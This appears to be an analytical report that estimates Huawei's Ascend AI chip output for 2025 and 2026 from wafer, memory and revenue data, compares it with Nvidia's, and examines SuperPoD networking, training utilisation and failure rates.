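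By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, which lawmakers were trying to include in the annual defence act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed adding a group of chip-export bills to the act on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the committee the same day. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks was still urging colleagues to pass the export-control measures a few days later.

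If Congress passes the House committee's version in December, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips exported or transferred within a foreign country after that, so it would not affect H20s already installed in Chinese data centres unless they were later transferred.

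## How many Ascend chips: estimates from wafers, memory and revenue

Outsiders estimate Huawei's Ascend chip production from the supplies that go into the chips or the money that customers pay for them. Estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to more than 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand, mainly because few people know how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get. The conclusion that Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia is much more secure.

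### The published estimates

The lowest figure for 2025 is 200,000 chips, which Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress. McGuire compares it with a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis, which estimated 805,000, called the official figure "significantly off the mark".

Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited unnamed people who said Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

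| Source | Method | Unit | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | Official assessment | AI chips | 200,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Model of die and memory supplies | Packages | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs from Chinese memory alone |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | 910C packages | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | The same | Dies, all models | | Up to 1.6 million |
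| McGuire, December 2025 | Median and high assumptions | Packages | 400,000 and 800,000 | 1 million and 2 million |
| IDC, 2026 | Shipment count | Cards | 812,000 | |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | Huawei's reported expectation | Packages | | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Model of memory supplies | Packages | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Bloomberg's 1.6 million, which looks like one of the highest figures for 2026, counts dies. The 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, leaving 400,000 for other models, enough for 400,000 single-die 910Bs or 200,000 two-die 950s. The total is therefore 800,000 to 1 million packages, which agrees with McGuire's median assumption. A forum post by DanX, in *invezz news on Huawei*, gives what appears to be the same target as 1.6 million "AI chips", which would double the count of any two-die model.

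SemiAnalysis also gives a separate figure of 1.6 million for the number of 910C packages that China's stock of foreign memory could supply. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) conflates the two figures and derives a ceiling of 1.6 million dies from the memory stock. Since each 910C has two dies, that memory would be enough for 3.2 million dies.

Counting in dies also reveals a disagreement between Epoch AI's and Bloomberg's figures. Every chip in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate has two compute dies, so 1.5 million packages need 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's maximum. Dies that Huawei had already stockpiled from TSMC may explain part of the gap, if Bloomberg's sources counted only new production. Huawei may also have raised its plans since 2025.

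Another conflict comes from a mismatched year. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 because of the memory shortage. SemiAnalysis's September report gave 805,000 for 2025 and, for 2026, a low range similar to the one McGuire cites. McGuire therefore described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published a slightly higher one.

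Confusing dies with packages can explain a factor of two, but not the fourfold gap between the Commerce Department's 200,000 and the estimates near 800,000. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs for 2025 also conflicts with the 653,000 in SemiAnalysis's total. IDC's count supports the higher figures and is useful because it tracks shipments instead of components. It would be weaker evidence if IDC relied on the same supply-chain sources or counted each 910C as two chips.

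### Counting wafers

The wafer method starts from the factory's capacity:

packages = wafers × share used for Ascend × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The table shows how many 910Cs SMIC could produce at each capacity if it made nothing else. These estimates use CSIS's early-2025 figures of 16 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 75 percent.

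| Wafers per month | Good dies per year | 910C packages per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 45,000 | 8.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 60,000 | 11.5 million | 4.3 million |
| 80,000 | 15.4 million | 5.8 million |

SemiAnalysis's own ceiling for 2026 is more than 5 million 910Cs. With 60,000 wafers a month, that would require a die yield of about 23 percent instead of 20, so the ceiling does not depend on an implausible improvement. SemiAnalysis also writes that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That claim makes sense per year but cannot be right per month, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies, including the faulty ones.

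Other estimates of SMIC's capacity are much lower than the one in the first row of the table. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also gives a 2025 capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers for all processes at 22 nanometres and below. SemiAnalysis calls its figure of 45,000 conservative, but it is near the top of that range, even though the range covers a much broader group of processes.

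These ceilings are far above any forecast because SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for other Chinese designers. The share of wafers that goes to Ascend is largely a business decision. SemiAnalysis argues that Huawei could make fewer phone chips without leaving China short of phones, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still order from TSMC. Huawei is also building its own factories. Production time is a tighter limit, because if an Ascend takes eight months from new wafer to finished package, wafers started after April do not add to that year's output.

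Huawei would need only a modest share of SMIC's capacity to meet Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, which includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. These contain 2.14 million dies of about 400 square millimetres, and roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. With a die yield of 35 percent and a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month, or 8 percent of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure for 2026. If the die yield were 13 percent and SMIC had 20,000 wafers a month, the chips would take up about 60 percent of them. Wafers could then be a serious constraint, especially since phone chips use the same production lines. TrendForce lists wafer capacity and memory as bottlenecks for Chinese chip designers, according to I-Connect007.

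### Counting memory

SemiAnalysis considers memory the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of stacks limits sales even if Huawei has spare compute dies. By SemiAnalysis's count, China obtained 13 million foreign stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million of those arrived in the month between the announcement of US controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Dividing 13 million by eight gives the 1.6 million 910Cs mentioned above, before any packaging losses.

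SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Its estimate of the maximum that wafer supply would allow that year is almost 20 times higher. The estimates are compatible because a finished chip needs both processor dies and memory, and the scarcer part limits output. SemiAnalysis also reports that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on memory, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which supports the view that memory is the bottleneck.

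Epoch AI calculates how much of the foreign stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei and that 80 percent of packages survive assembly. It then subtracts the memory used in late 2024 and 2025 by about 300,000 910Bs, with four 16 GB stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight:

Huawei's stacks: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million

used for 910Bs: 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million

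used for 910Cs: 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million

left over: 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8 million

further 910Cs: 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

The result is sensitive because it is a small remainder from two large numbers:

| Assumption changed | Further 910Cs |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Packaging yield of 70% | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 410,000 |
| Huawei received 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
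| Huawei had made 300,000 910Cs instead of 610,000 | 590,000 |

If packaging yield is lower than Epoch AI assumes, Huawei ruined more memory making its earlier chips and will ruin more of what remains. Huawei's share of the memory stacks is just as important and no better known. According to IDC's data, Huawei accounted for 812,000 of the 1.65 million cards that Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, or 49 percent. Huawei could still have an 80 percent share of the memory if the other vendors' cards each carry much less, but the shipment data do not establish this.

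The last row may explain why Bloomberg and Epoch AI disagree about 2025. If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs that year, as Bloomberg's sources implied, the leftover memory would support 590,000 more, close to the 600,000 those sources said Huawei planned for 2026. Both accounts then give about 900,000 910Cs over the two years and differ mainly on when Huawei made them. The match may be a coincidence, but a fixed stock of memory would also produce it.

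Epoch AI describes the 13 million stacks as a stockpile built up in the last months of 2024, while SemiAnalysis presents them as everything China procured. If Huawei had used some of them earlier in 2024, the remaining memory would be enough for 50,000 fewer 910Cs for every 100,000 910Bs left out of the subtraction.

### The guess about smuggled memory

Epoch AI adds smuggled memory to the stockpile, and calls this part of its estimate "highly speculative". It starts from SemiAnalysis's allegation that two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-working chips that had usable HBM attached. Both companies publish monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats revenue above their usual level as payment for smuggled memory, converts it to gigabytes at $15 each, and assigns 80 percent of the memory to Huawei.

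This gives enough memory for about 150,000 more 910Cs, plus 80,000 950DTs from a separate flow in 2026. At the same 80 percent packaging yield, these numbers imply roughly $450 million of unexplained revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

A jump in revenue does not show what a distributor sold or who received it, and it could also come from legal sales or higher prices. The estimate also depends on the price of memory. If smuggled memory sold for $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as many chips. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that soaring memory costs led Chinese chip designers to raise their own prices in 2026. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed this channel had closed because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, though it thought other channels might exist.

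Epoch AI also assumes that the memory smuggled in 2025 was HBM3 or HBM3E and that Huawei put it in 910Cs, saving older stacks for 2026. TechInsights found only the older HBM2E in the samples it reported on, so little physical evidence supports the scenario with 150,000 extra 910Cs.

### Chinese-made memory

Once the foreign stock runs out, Huawei's supply of HBM will depend mostly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this output falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent by 2028 as other designers compete for it. Epoch AI also includes a smaller maker, XMC, and assumes that it produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

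Timing has a larger effect than any of these shares. Multiplying 30,000 wafers a month by 12 gives 360,000 for 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that monthly rate only in December, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. If CXMT increases the number of wafers it starts each month steadily, about 106,000 wafers end up in chips completed in 2026.

Epoch AI calculates that the two adjustments cut Huawei's output of 950DTs using Chinese HBM from nearly a million to 240,000. Both adjustments are reasonable for a factory that is still expanding, but if CXMT's expansion came early in the year, the 240,000 estimate would be much too low.

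SemiAnalysis's older forecast of 2 million stacks from CXMT provides a rough check. The 950DT uses four stacks, half as many as the 910C. If Huawei received 75 percent of CXMT's stacks and lost 20 percent of packages in assembly, it could make 300,000 950DTs. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, although both figures rely on SemiAnalysis's assessment of CXMT.

### From 1.5 million units to a share of Nvidia's output

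Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, come from a reported plan instead of a calculation based on memory supply. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two insiders for the plan. Its sources said the chip uses "traditional DDR memory", which supports Epoch AI's view that it does not use scarce HBM. They also described a premium version with HBM, so any premium units among the 750,000 would compete with the 950DT for that memory.

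The full estimate combines the reported plan with the memory supplies:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | About 880,000 |

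The sum counts every 950 at the headline 1 PFLOPS, and it matches Epoch AI's published total if each 910C has a 16-bit peak of 780 TFLOPS. Rating the 950PR at 804 TFLOPS, the figure for its 28-core grade, lowers the sum by 74,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8 percent.

The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends agrees with Epoch AI's unit total. However, the two figures are only partly independent, because Epoch AI's estimate already includes Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR. That plan could also be delayed, and Huawei would have little time to catch up because it expected full-scale 950PR shipments only in the second half of the year.

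Huawei's total is 3.8 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, or 3.5 percent with the lower grade for the 950PR. Nvidia makes almost four times as many chips, and they average 6.6 times the performance of Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6 percent. McGuire's high case for 2026 uses quite different inputs, 2 million Ascends and 6.75 million Nvidia chips, but also comes to about 4 percent. To reach 10 percent of Nvidia's total, Huawei would need to make about 2.8 million more 950s than Epoch AI expects.

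Huawei does better in memory bandwidth. The same 1.5 million units have as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or about 5.6 percent of Nvidia's total on Epoch AI's figures.

### Checking against revenue

The Financial Times reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Arámburo wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify these figures. Dividing revenue by an average price gives an estimate of the number of chips, but this requires knowing the price and what else the revenue includes.

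Revenue of $7.5 billion in 2025 would mean an average price of $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, $18,750 for 400,000, or $37,500 for 200,000. Huawei was quoting about that last price for the newer 950DT in September 2026, after the memory shortage had pushed prices up. This makes 200,000 look too low, but it does not settle the choice between 400,000 and 800,000. A 384-chip Huawei system reportedly sells for $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including the network and servers. If most of the revenue came from such systems, it would mean only about 350,000 chips.

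The same method gives 750,000 cards for 2026, half of Epoch AI's total, if the average price is $16,000. But an analyst also gets $16,000 by dividing $12 billion by the planned 750,000 950PRs, and a price derived that way cannot serve as a check on the number of cards.

The reported prices vary too much to establish an average. RTHK gives about 50,000 yuan ($7,500) for the 950PR and 70,000 yuan ($10,400) for the version with HBM. China Economic Review reports an indicated price of more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the 950DT, up 20 to 50 percent in two months. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000.

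Even at the lower prices, Epoch AI's mix of chips would bring in more than the reported $12 billion. The 950PRs would bring in $5.6 billion and the 950DTs $6.4 billion, leaving nothing for 430,000 910Cs. Huawei's forecast probably leaves out most of the 950DTs, because it covered orders received by the spring, mostly for the 950PR, and the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. Without the 950DTs, $6.4 billion remains for the 910Cs, or about $15,000 each. Epoch AI's count is then consistent with the revenue, but so is a smaller number of more expensive chips.

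### Checking against installed systems

Another check is Huawei's September 2026 claim, also reported by TechNode, that more than 1,000 910C systems had been deployed. If each system has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei had made roughly 900,000 910Cs by then, assuming steady production in 2026, so about two-fifths would be in these systems. The rest could be in smaller servers, warehouses or systems still being assembled.

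This check mainly sets a minimum. It assumes that Huawei's claim is true, that "deployed" means installed, and that customers bought full-size systems. If so, the cumulative total cannot be well below 384,000. That is compatible with every 2025 estimate in the first table, including the Commerce Department's, because Huawei had more than eight months of 2026 to make more chips.

Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out by August. We would expect this if Huawei were running through a limited stock of old memory, but strong demand could also exhaust a large supply.

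### The case that China's capacity is understated

Past forecasts have underestimated how Huawei would adapt. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Ascend output to fall in 2026 unless smuggling increased, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models or large-scale inference. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. Epoch AI's figures imply 990,000 chips using only Chinese memory in 2026, more than three times SemiAnalysis's forecast.

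Chinese memory makers could also expand faster than Epoch AI assumes. SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools and could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half its total wafer capacity. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind in HBM, with CXMT shipping HBM3E equivalents in 2026, while Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations. XMC's output is also uncertain, and Epoch AI assumes it is a tenth of CXMT's.

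The effect of these possibilities on the 2026 total is easy to calculate:

| Change to Epoch AI's estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| XMC makes half as much HBM as CXMT | 940,000 | 4.1% |
| Four times as much Chinese HBM | 1.24 million | 5.4% |
| Twice as many 950PRs | 1.26 million | 5.5% |
| All of these together | 1.85 million | 8.0% |

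The combined case would more than double Huawei's output, which would greatly help Chinese developers waiting for chips, but Nvidia would still be 12 times ahead. So far, the price rises of 2026 are evidence against the faster memory expansion. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent in two months, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised theirs by similar amounts. Buyers would have less reason to accept such increases if CXMT already had plenty of HBM to sell.

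The investment research firm Bernstein is more optimistic about later years. According to Park, it expects Chinese companies to supply 55 percent of the country's AI chips by 2027 and domestic capacity to exceed demand by 2028. A large gap with Nvidia could remain even then, because Chinese supply could cover Chinese demand and still be small by world standards. The forecast also depends on how quickly demand grows. McGuire expects exponential growth, in which case the same factories would fall further behind demand.

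Epoch AI's answer to the optimistic case is that more memory would soon expose the weakness of the chips themselves. Using only Chinese HBM, it breaks Nvidia's advantage into two parts:

2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much performance per gigabyte = about 200

2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much performance per gigabyte = about 100

Nvidia's move to stronger chips thus offsets most of China's gains in memory. The 2028 figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have, and less memory per chip would raise the performance per gigabyte.

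Epoch AI also tests two extreme scenarios. In one, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, for more than $40 billion. Huawei's output that year rises from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million, about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In the other, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

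These scenarios make a convincing case that Huawei will not overtake Nvidia this decade. They are less useful for estimating how much training China could do, since even the 2028 smuggling scenario would give Huawei more than 12 times its 2026 output.

### How policy can upset an estimate

Estimating China's new computing power requires counting more than Ascends, because much of it may come from other chips. The forecaster Erich Grunewald expected China to acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 percent of this to come from legally imported H200s, 25 percent from Ascends made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

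Nvidia had not shipped any of the expected H200s by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes a Chinese concern that the chips would leave the country's AI development dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips by the time the Trump administration agreed to the sales.

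Without any H200s, Grunewald's total would fall to 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the 90 percent interval, and the share from Chinese-made Ascends would rise from 25 to 63 percent. Both changes would occur even if Grunewald's assumptions about SMIC, CXMT and Huawei were correct.

A policy change could instead raise the total by just as much. If the 879,000 American chips licensed for China by November 2026 were all H200s and China let them in, they would add about 879,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

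Market shares are misleading for the same reason. Xu, the Huawei chairman, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia was far ahead, with 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million cards IDC counted. If Nvidia's sales in China drop to almost nothing, Huawei can take the lead without making more chips.

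## From Huawei's SuperPoDs to training runs

Even an exact count of Ascend chips would overstate how much training they can do, because chips in a large run lose time waiting for data from one another. When one chip fails, the others usually have to stop too. Software also greatly affects how fast chips run. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

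Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them over a fast network. Its best-documented training run used about 6,000 Ascend chips at a claimed utilisation of 30 percent, but its published speeds imply only 14 to 20 percent by the simplest calculation. DeepSeek, the best-known outside developer to attempt full training on Ascend chips, failed to train its R2 model on them. It now uses the chips for inference and reportedly plans to try training again in 2027.

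### Which SuperPoDs have shipped

In March 2025, Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which joins up to 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. CloudMatrix384 is strictly the name of the Huawei Cloud service that runs on this hardware, but analysts use it for both. Xu gave the system's peak as 300 PFLOPS. That works out to 781 TFLOPS per chip, which fits the 16-bit figures for the 910C. Customers have had this system in quantity since 2025.

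Huawei lists its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 1,024 chips instead of the 8,192 that Xu announced. The full design would fill 160 cabinets, 128 of them for computing. Each computing cabinet holds 64 chips, and 16 of them form a group of 1,024 chips, which is the version Huawei lists. The full system has eight such groups.

Other evidence also points to the smaller size. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (Li, 2026) reports that the system Huawei first showed in public, in July 2026, had 1,024 chips. Two months later, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (Dong and Bai, 2026) gave 1,024 as that generation's maximum. There is no public evidence that Huawei has delivered a system with 8,192 chips.

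Press reports often confuse the 1,024-chip and 8,192-chip systems. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes an 8,192-chip design but gives its peak as 2 EFLOPS at FP4, which is the peak of the 1,024-chip system. Dividing that figure by 8,192 would understate each chip's peak by a factor of eight. The report also mentions 256 terabytes of unified memory, the range of memory that programs can address across the system, including ordinary memory attached to the processors. The 1,024 Ascends themselves carry about 98 terabytes.

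### One-way and two-way bandwidth

A link that sends 1 terabyte per second (TB/s) while receiving 1 TB/s can be advertised as either 1 TB/s or 2 TB/s. Huawei and Nvidia normally advertise the two-way figure, while many analysts use the one-way figure.

| System | Chips | Two-way bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | One-way bandwidth per chip (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
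| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, as announced | 8,192 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, as listed | 1,024 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell chips | 72 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin chips | 72 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Xu did not say whether the 950's 2 TB/s was a one-way or two-way figure. Epoch AI infers that it is two-way, because Xu called it 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth, and the 910C has about 0.4 TB/s each way, or 0.8 in total. Huawei's product page supports this inference, since it lists 1.68 TB/s and labels that figure "bidirectional". An analyst who compared the 950's 2 TB/s with the 910C's one-way 0.4 would conclude that the links had become five times as fast, when Xu claimed 2.5 times.

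The announced system would have slightly faster links than Nvidia's Blackwell system, but the listed one has slightly slower links. A weaker chip needs less data per second to run at full speed, and the listed 950DT has about seven times as much link bandwidth relative to peak FP4 performance as Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Bandwidth between neighbouring chips is therefore one of Huawei's strengths.

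### The rate between distant chips

These figures give the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. How much reaches another chip depends on the network between them. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can send at its full rate at once without congesting the network. Engineers call such a network non-blocking, and Epoch AI reports that CloudMatrix 384 also has one, at 0.4 TB/s per chip.

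Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI. Chips in the same cabinet have short, direct connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several layers of shared links, any of which may be congested. The 1 TB/s is therefore the most each chip can send, and distant chips may receive much less.

Two measurements would show how far each chip's usable bandwidth falls below 1 TB/s, but Huawei publishes neither. Pairwise bandwidth is the rate between two particular chips, and bisection bandwidth is the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. If the 8,192-chip network were non-blocking, 4,096 chips could each send 1 TB/s to the other half, for a total of about 4,100 TB/s. If, for illustration, the shared links carried only a quarter of that, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s whenever all 4,096 sent data to the other half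 at once.

Xu's total of 16.3 petabytes a second does not fill this gap, because it only adds up what all the chips can send and receive (8,192 chips at about 2 TB/s each). It would be the same however narrow the shared links were.

Nvidia's systems also slow down, from 0.9 to 0.1 TB/s per chip, once data leaves the 72-chip rack, as it must in any large training run. The 950's distant links would have to lose almost nine-tenths of their nominal speed to be as slow as Nvidia's links between racks. Developers on both systems must keep the heaviest traffic local, but Nvidia's users can plan with a published figure for the slower links.

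A larger fast network helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. Epoch AI considers the SuperPoD well suited to this, because the messages between experts are small and depend more on low latency than on high bandwidth. But Epoch AI does not think the evidence from real workloads is strong enough to assume that the network makes up for weaker chips.

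### NVL144 and NVL72

In Xu's comparison, the 8,192-chip SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times as much computing power as the system Nvidia then called NVL144. Nvidia had named that system after its 144 compute dies. In 2026 it renamed the system NVL72, after its 72 packages, each containing two dies.

Xu's first ratio divides the number of Huawei packages by the number of Nvidia dies. The SuperPoD would have 114 times as many packages as the Nvidia system, so Xu understated Huawei's lead in package count by half. The second ratio compares whole systems and does not depend on how anyone counts chips. It implies a peak of about 1.2 EFLOPS at FP8 for the Nvidia system, or 16.6 PFLOPS per package. An analyst who took "144" to mean packages would get 8.3 PFLOPS and underestimate each package's performance by half.

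The change in Huawei's own system matters more. The listed SuperPoD has only 0.94 EFLOPS at FP8. On Xu's figures, its 16 computing cabinets would therefore deliver about a fifth less compute than a single Nvidia rack, instead of 6.7 times as much.

### Utilisation when running a model

Two Huawei papers from 2025, one on inference and one on training, give enough detail to recompute utilisation. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384. They divided the chips into a pool for prefill and a pool for decode, and added a shared memory pool that stores earlier prompts. Huawei can enlarge each pool separately. They also spread the model's experts over as many as 320 dies, with one expert on each.

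DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. At two operations per active parameter, each chip achieved:

prefill: 2 × 37 billion × 6,688 tokens per second = 495 TFLOPS

decode: 2 × 37 billion × 1,943 tokens per second = 144 TFLOPS

Prefill used 33 percent of the package's 8-bit peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS, and decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth, used 10 percent. When each user had to receive a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, decode fell to 538 tokens a second, or less than 3 percent of peak. These percentages are slightly low because they leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

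None of these percentages can stand in for training utilisation, because training also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and then combine the results from all the chips.

### Utilisation in the Pangu training run

The best source on training is *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, which describes how Huawei trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on "6K Ascend NPUs". Zuo and colleagues report 39 billion active parameters. The Pangu Team chose the model's shape to suit the hardware, using a simulator to compare about 10,000 designs. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds per training step for the final run, and the actual time was 17.2 seconds.

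The team's first version ran at 18.9 percent utilisation on about 4,000 chips. Three groups of software changes raised this to 30.0 percent on about 6,000. The new software treated traffic between servers separately from traffic inside them, and overlapped both with computation. It saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results and temporarily moving others to the host computer. It also predicted which experts would be busiest and moved them between chips to even out the load.

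The paper's speeds allow a check using the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. The team split each copy of the model across 128 chips, so "6K" and "4K" probably mean 6,144 and 4,096, which are both multiples of 128.

first version: 6 × 39 billion × 610,000 tokens per second ÷ 4,096 chips = 35 TFLOPS per chip

final version: 6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million tokens per second ÷ 6,144 chips = 56 TFLOPS per chip

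If 56 TFLOPS is 30 percent of peak, the peak is 185 TFLOPS. The paper's first version implies almost exactly the same peak, so the paper is internally consistent. But the 910B grades have peaks of 280 to 400 TFLOPS, which would make 56 TFLOPS only 14 to 20 percent of peak.

The paper does not name the chip used for training. It was probably a 910B, because the paper's simulations model the "Ascend 910B", though they don't specify the grade. A different chip would not resolve the discrepancy, since one die of a 910C is rated at 376 TFLOPS.

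More likely, the team also counted the operations in attention. How many this adds depends on the length of the training sequences. If they were 8,192 tokens long, as in one of the paper's smaller experiments, and the attention layers had the same dimensions as DeepSeek's, a full count would raise the number of operations by about half. The implied peak would then be about 280 TFLOPS, the rating of the 910B4. Huawei's 30 percent may therefore be correct by its own method of counting.

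The difference still matters for estimates because analysts usually calculate a model's training compute with the six-operations rule, which leaves out attention. To work out how large a model a group of Ascends could train, they should use a utilisation counted the same way, which for this run is 14 to 20 percent.

In his 2025 speech, Xu also projected that the 8,192-chip SuperPoD would train at 4.91 million tokens a second, 17 times the speed of the 384-chip system. It has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would process about 600 tokens a second, a fifth fewer than the 750 for each 910C. This is plausible if both systems train at 16 bits, because the 950's peak at that precision is lower than the 910C's. Xu did not name the model, so the speeds cannot be converted into utilisation. If the model had 39 billion active parameters, like Pangu, the 950DT would run at 14 percent of its FP8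 peak or 26 percent of its FP16 peak.

### Failures during a run

Utilisation figures normally cover only the time a system is working, so an estimate must subtract the time lost to failures separately. Tao (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 Nvidia chips, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Tao attributes the interruptions to the limits of conventional networks between servers. Meta attributed most of them to faulty chips, memory and other hardware, which a better network would not prevent.

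At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 8,192 Ascends would stop about four times a day. The cost depends on how quickly it restarts:

| Time lost per interruption | Share of the run lost |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% |
| 1 hour | 17% |
| 3 hours | 50% |

The lost time includes any work done since the system last saved its progress. Huawei says its Ascend 950 cloud service can recover within 10 minutes and sustain training for 40 days, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). These are design claims, not records of a customer's run. A 90-day run would also last more than twice as long as the 40 days Huawei claims.

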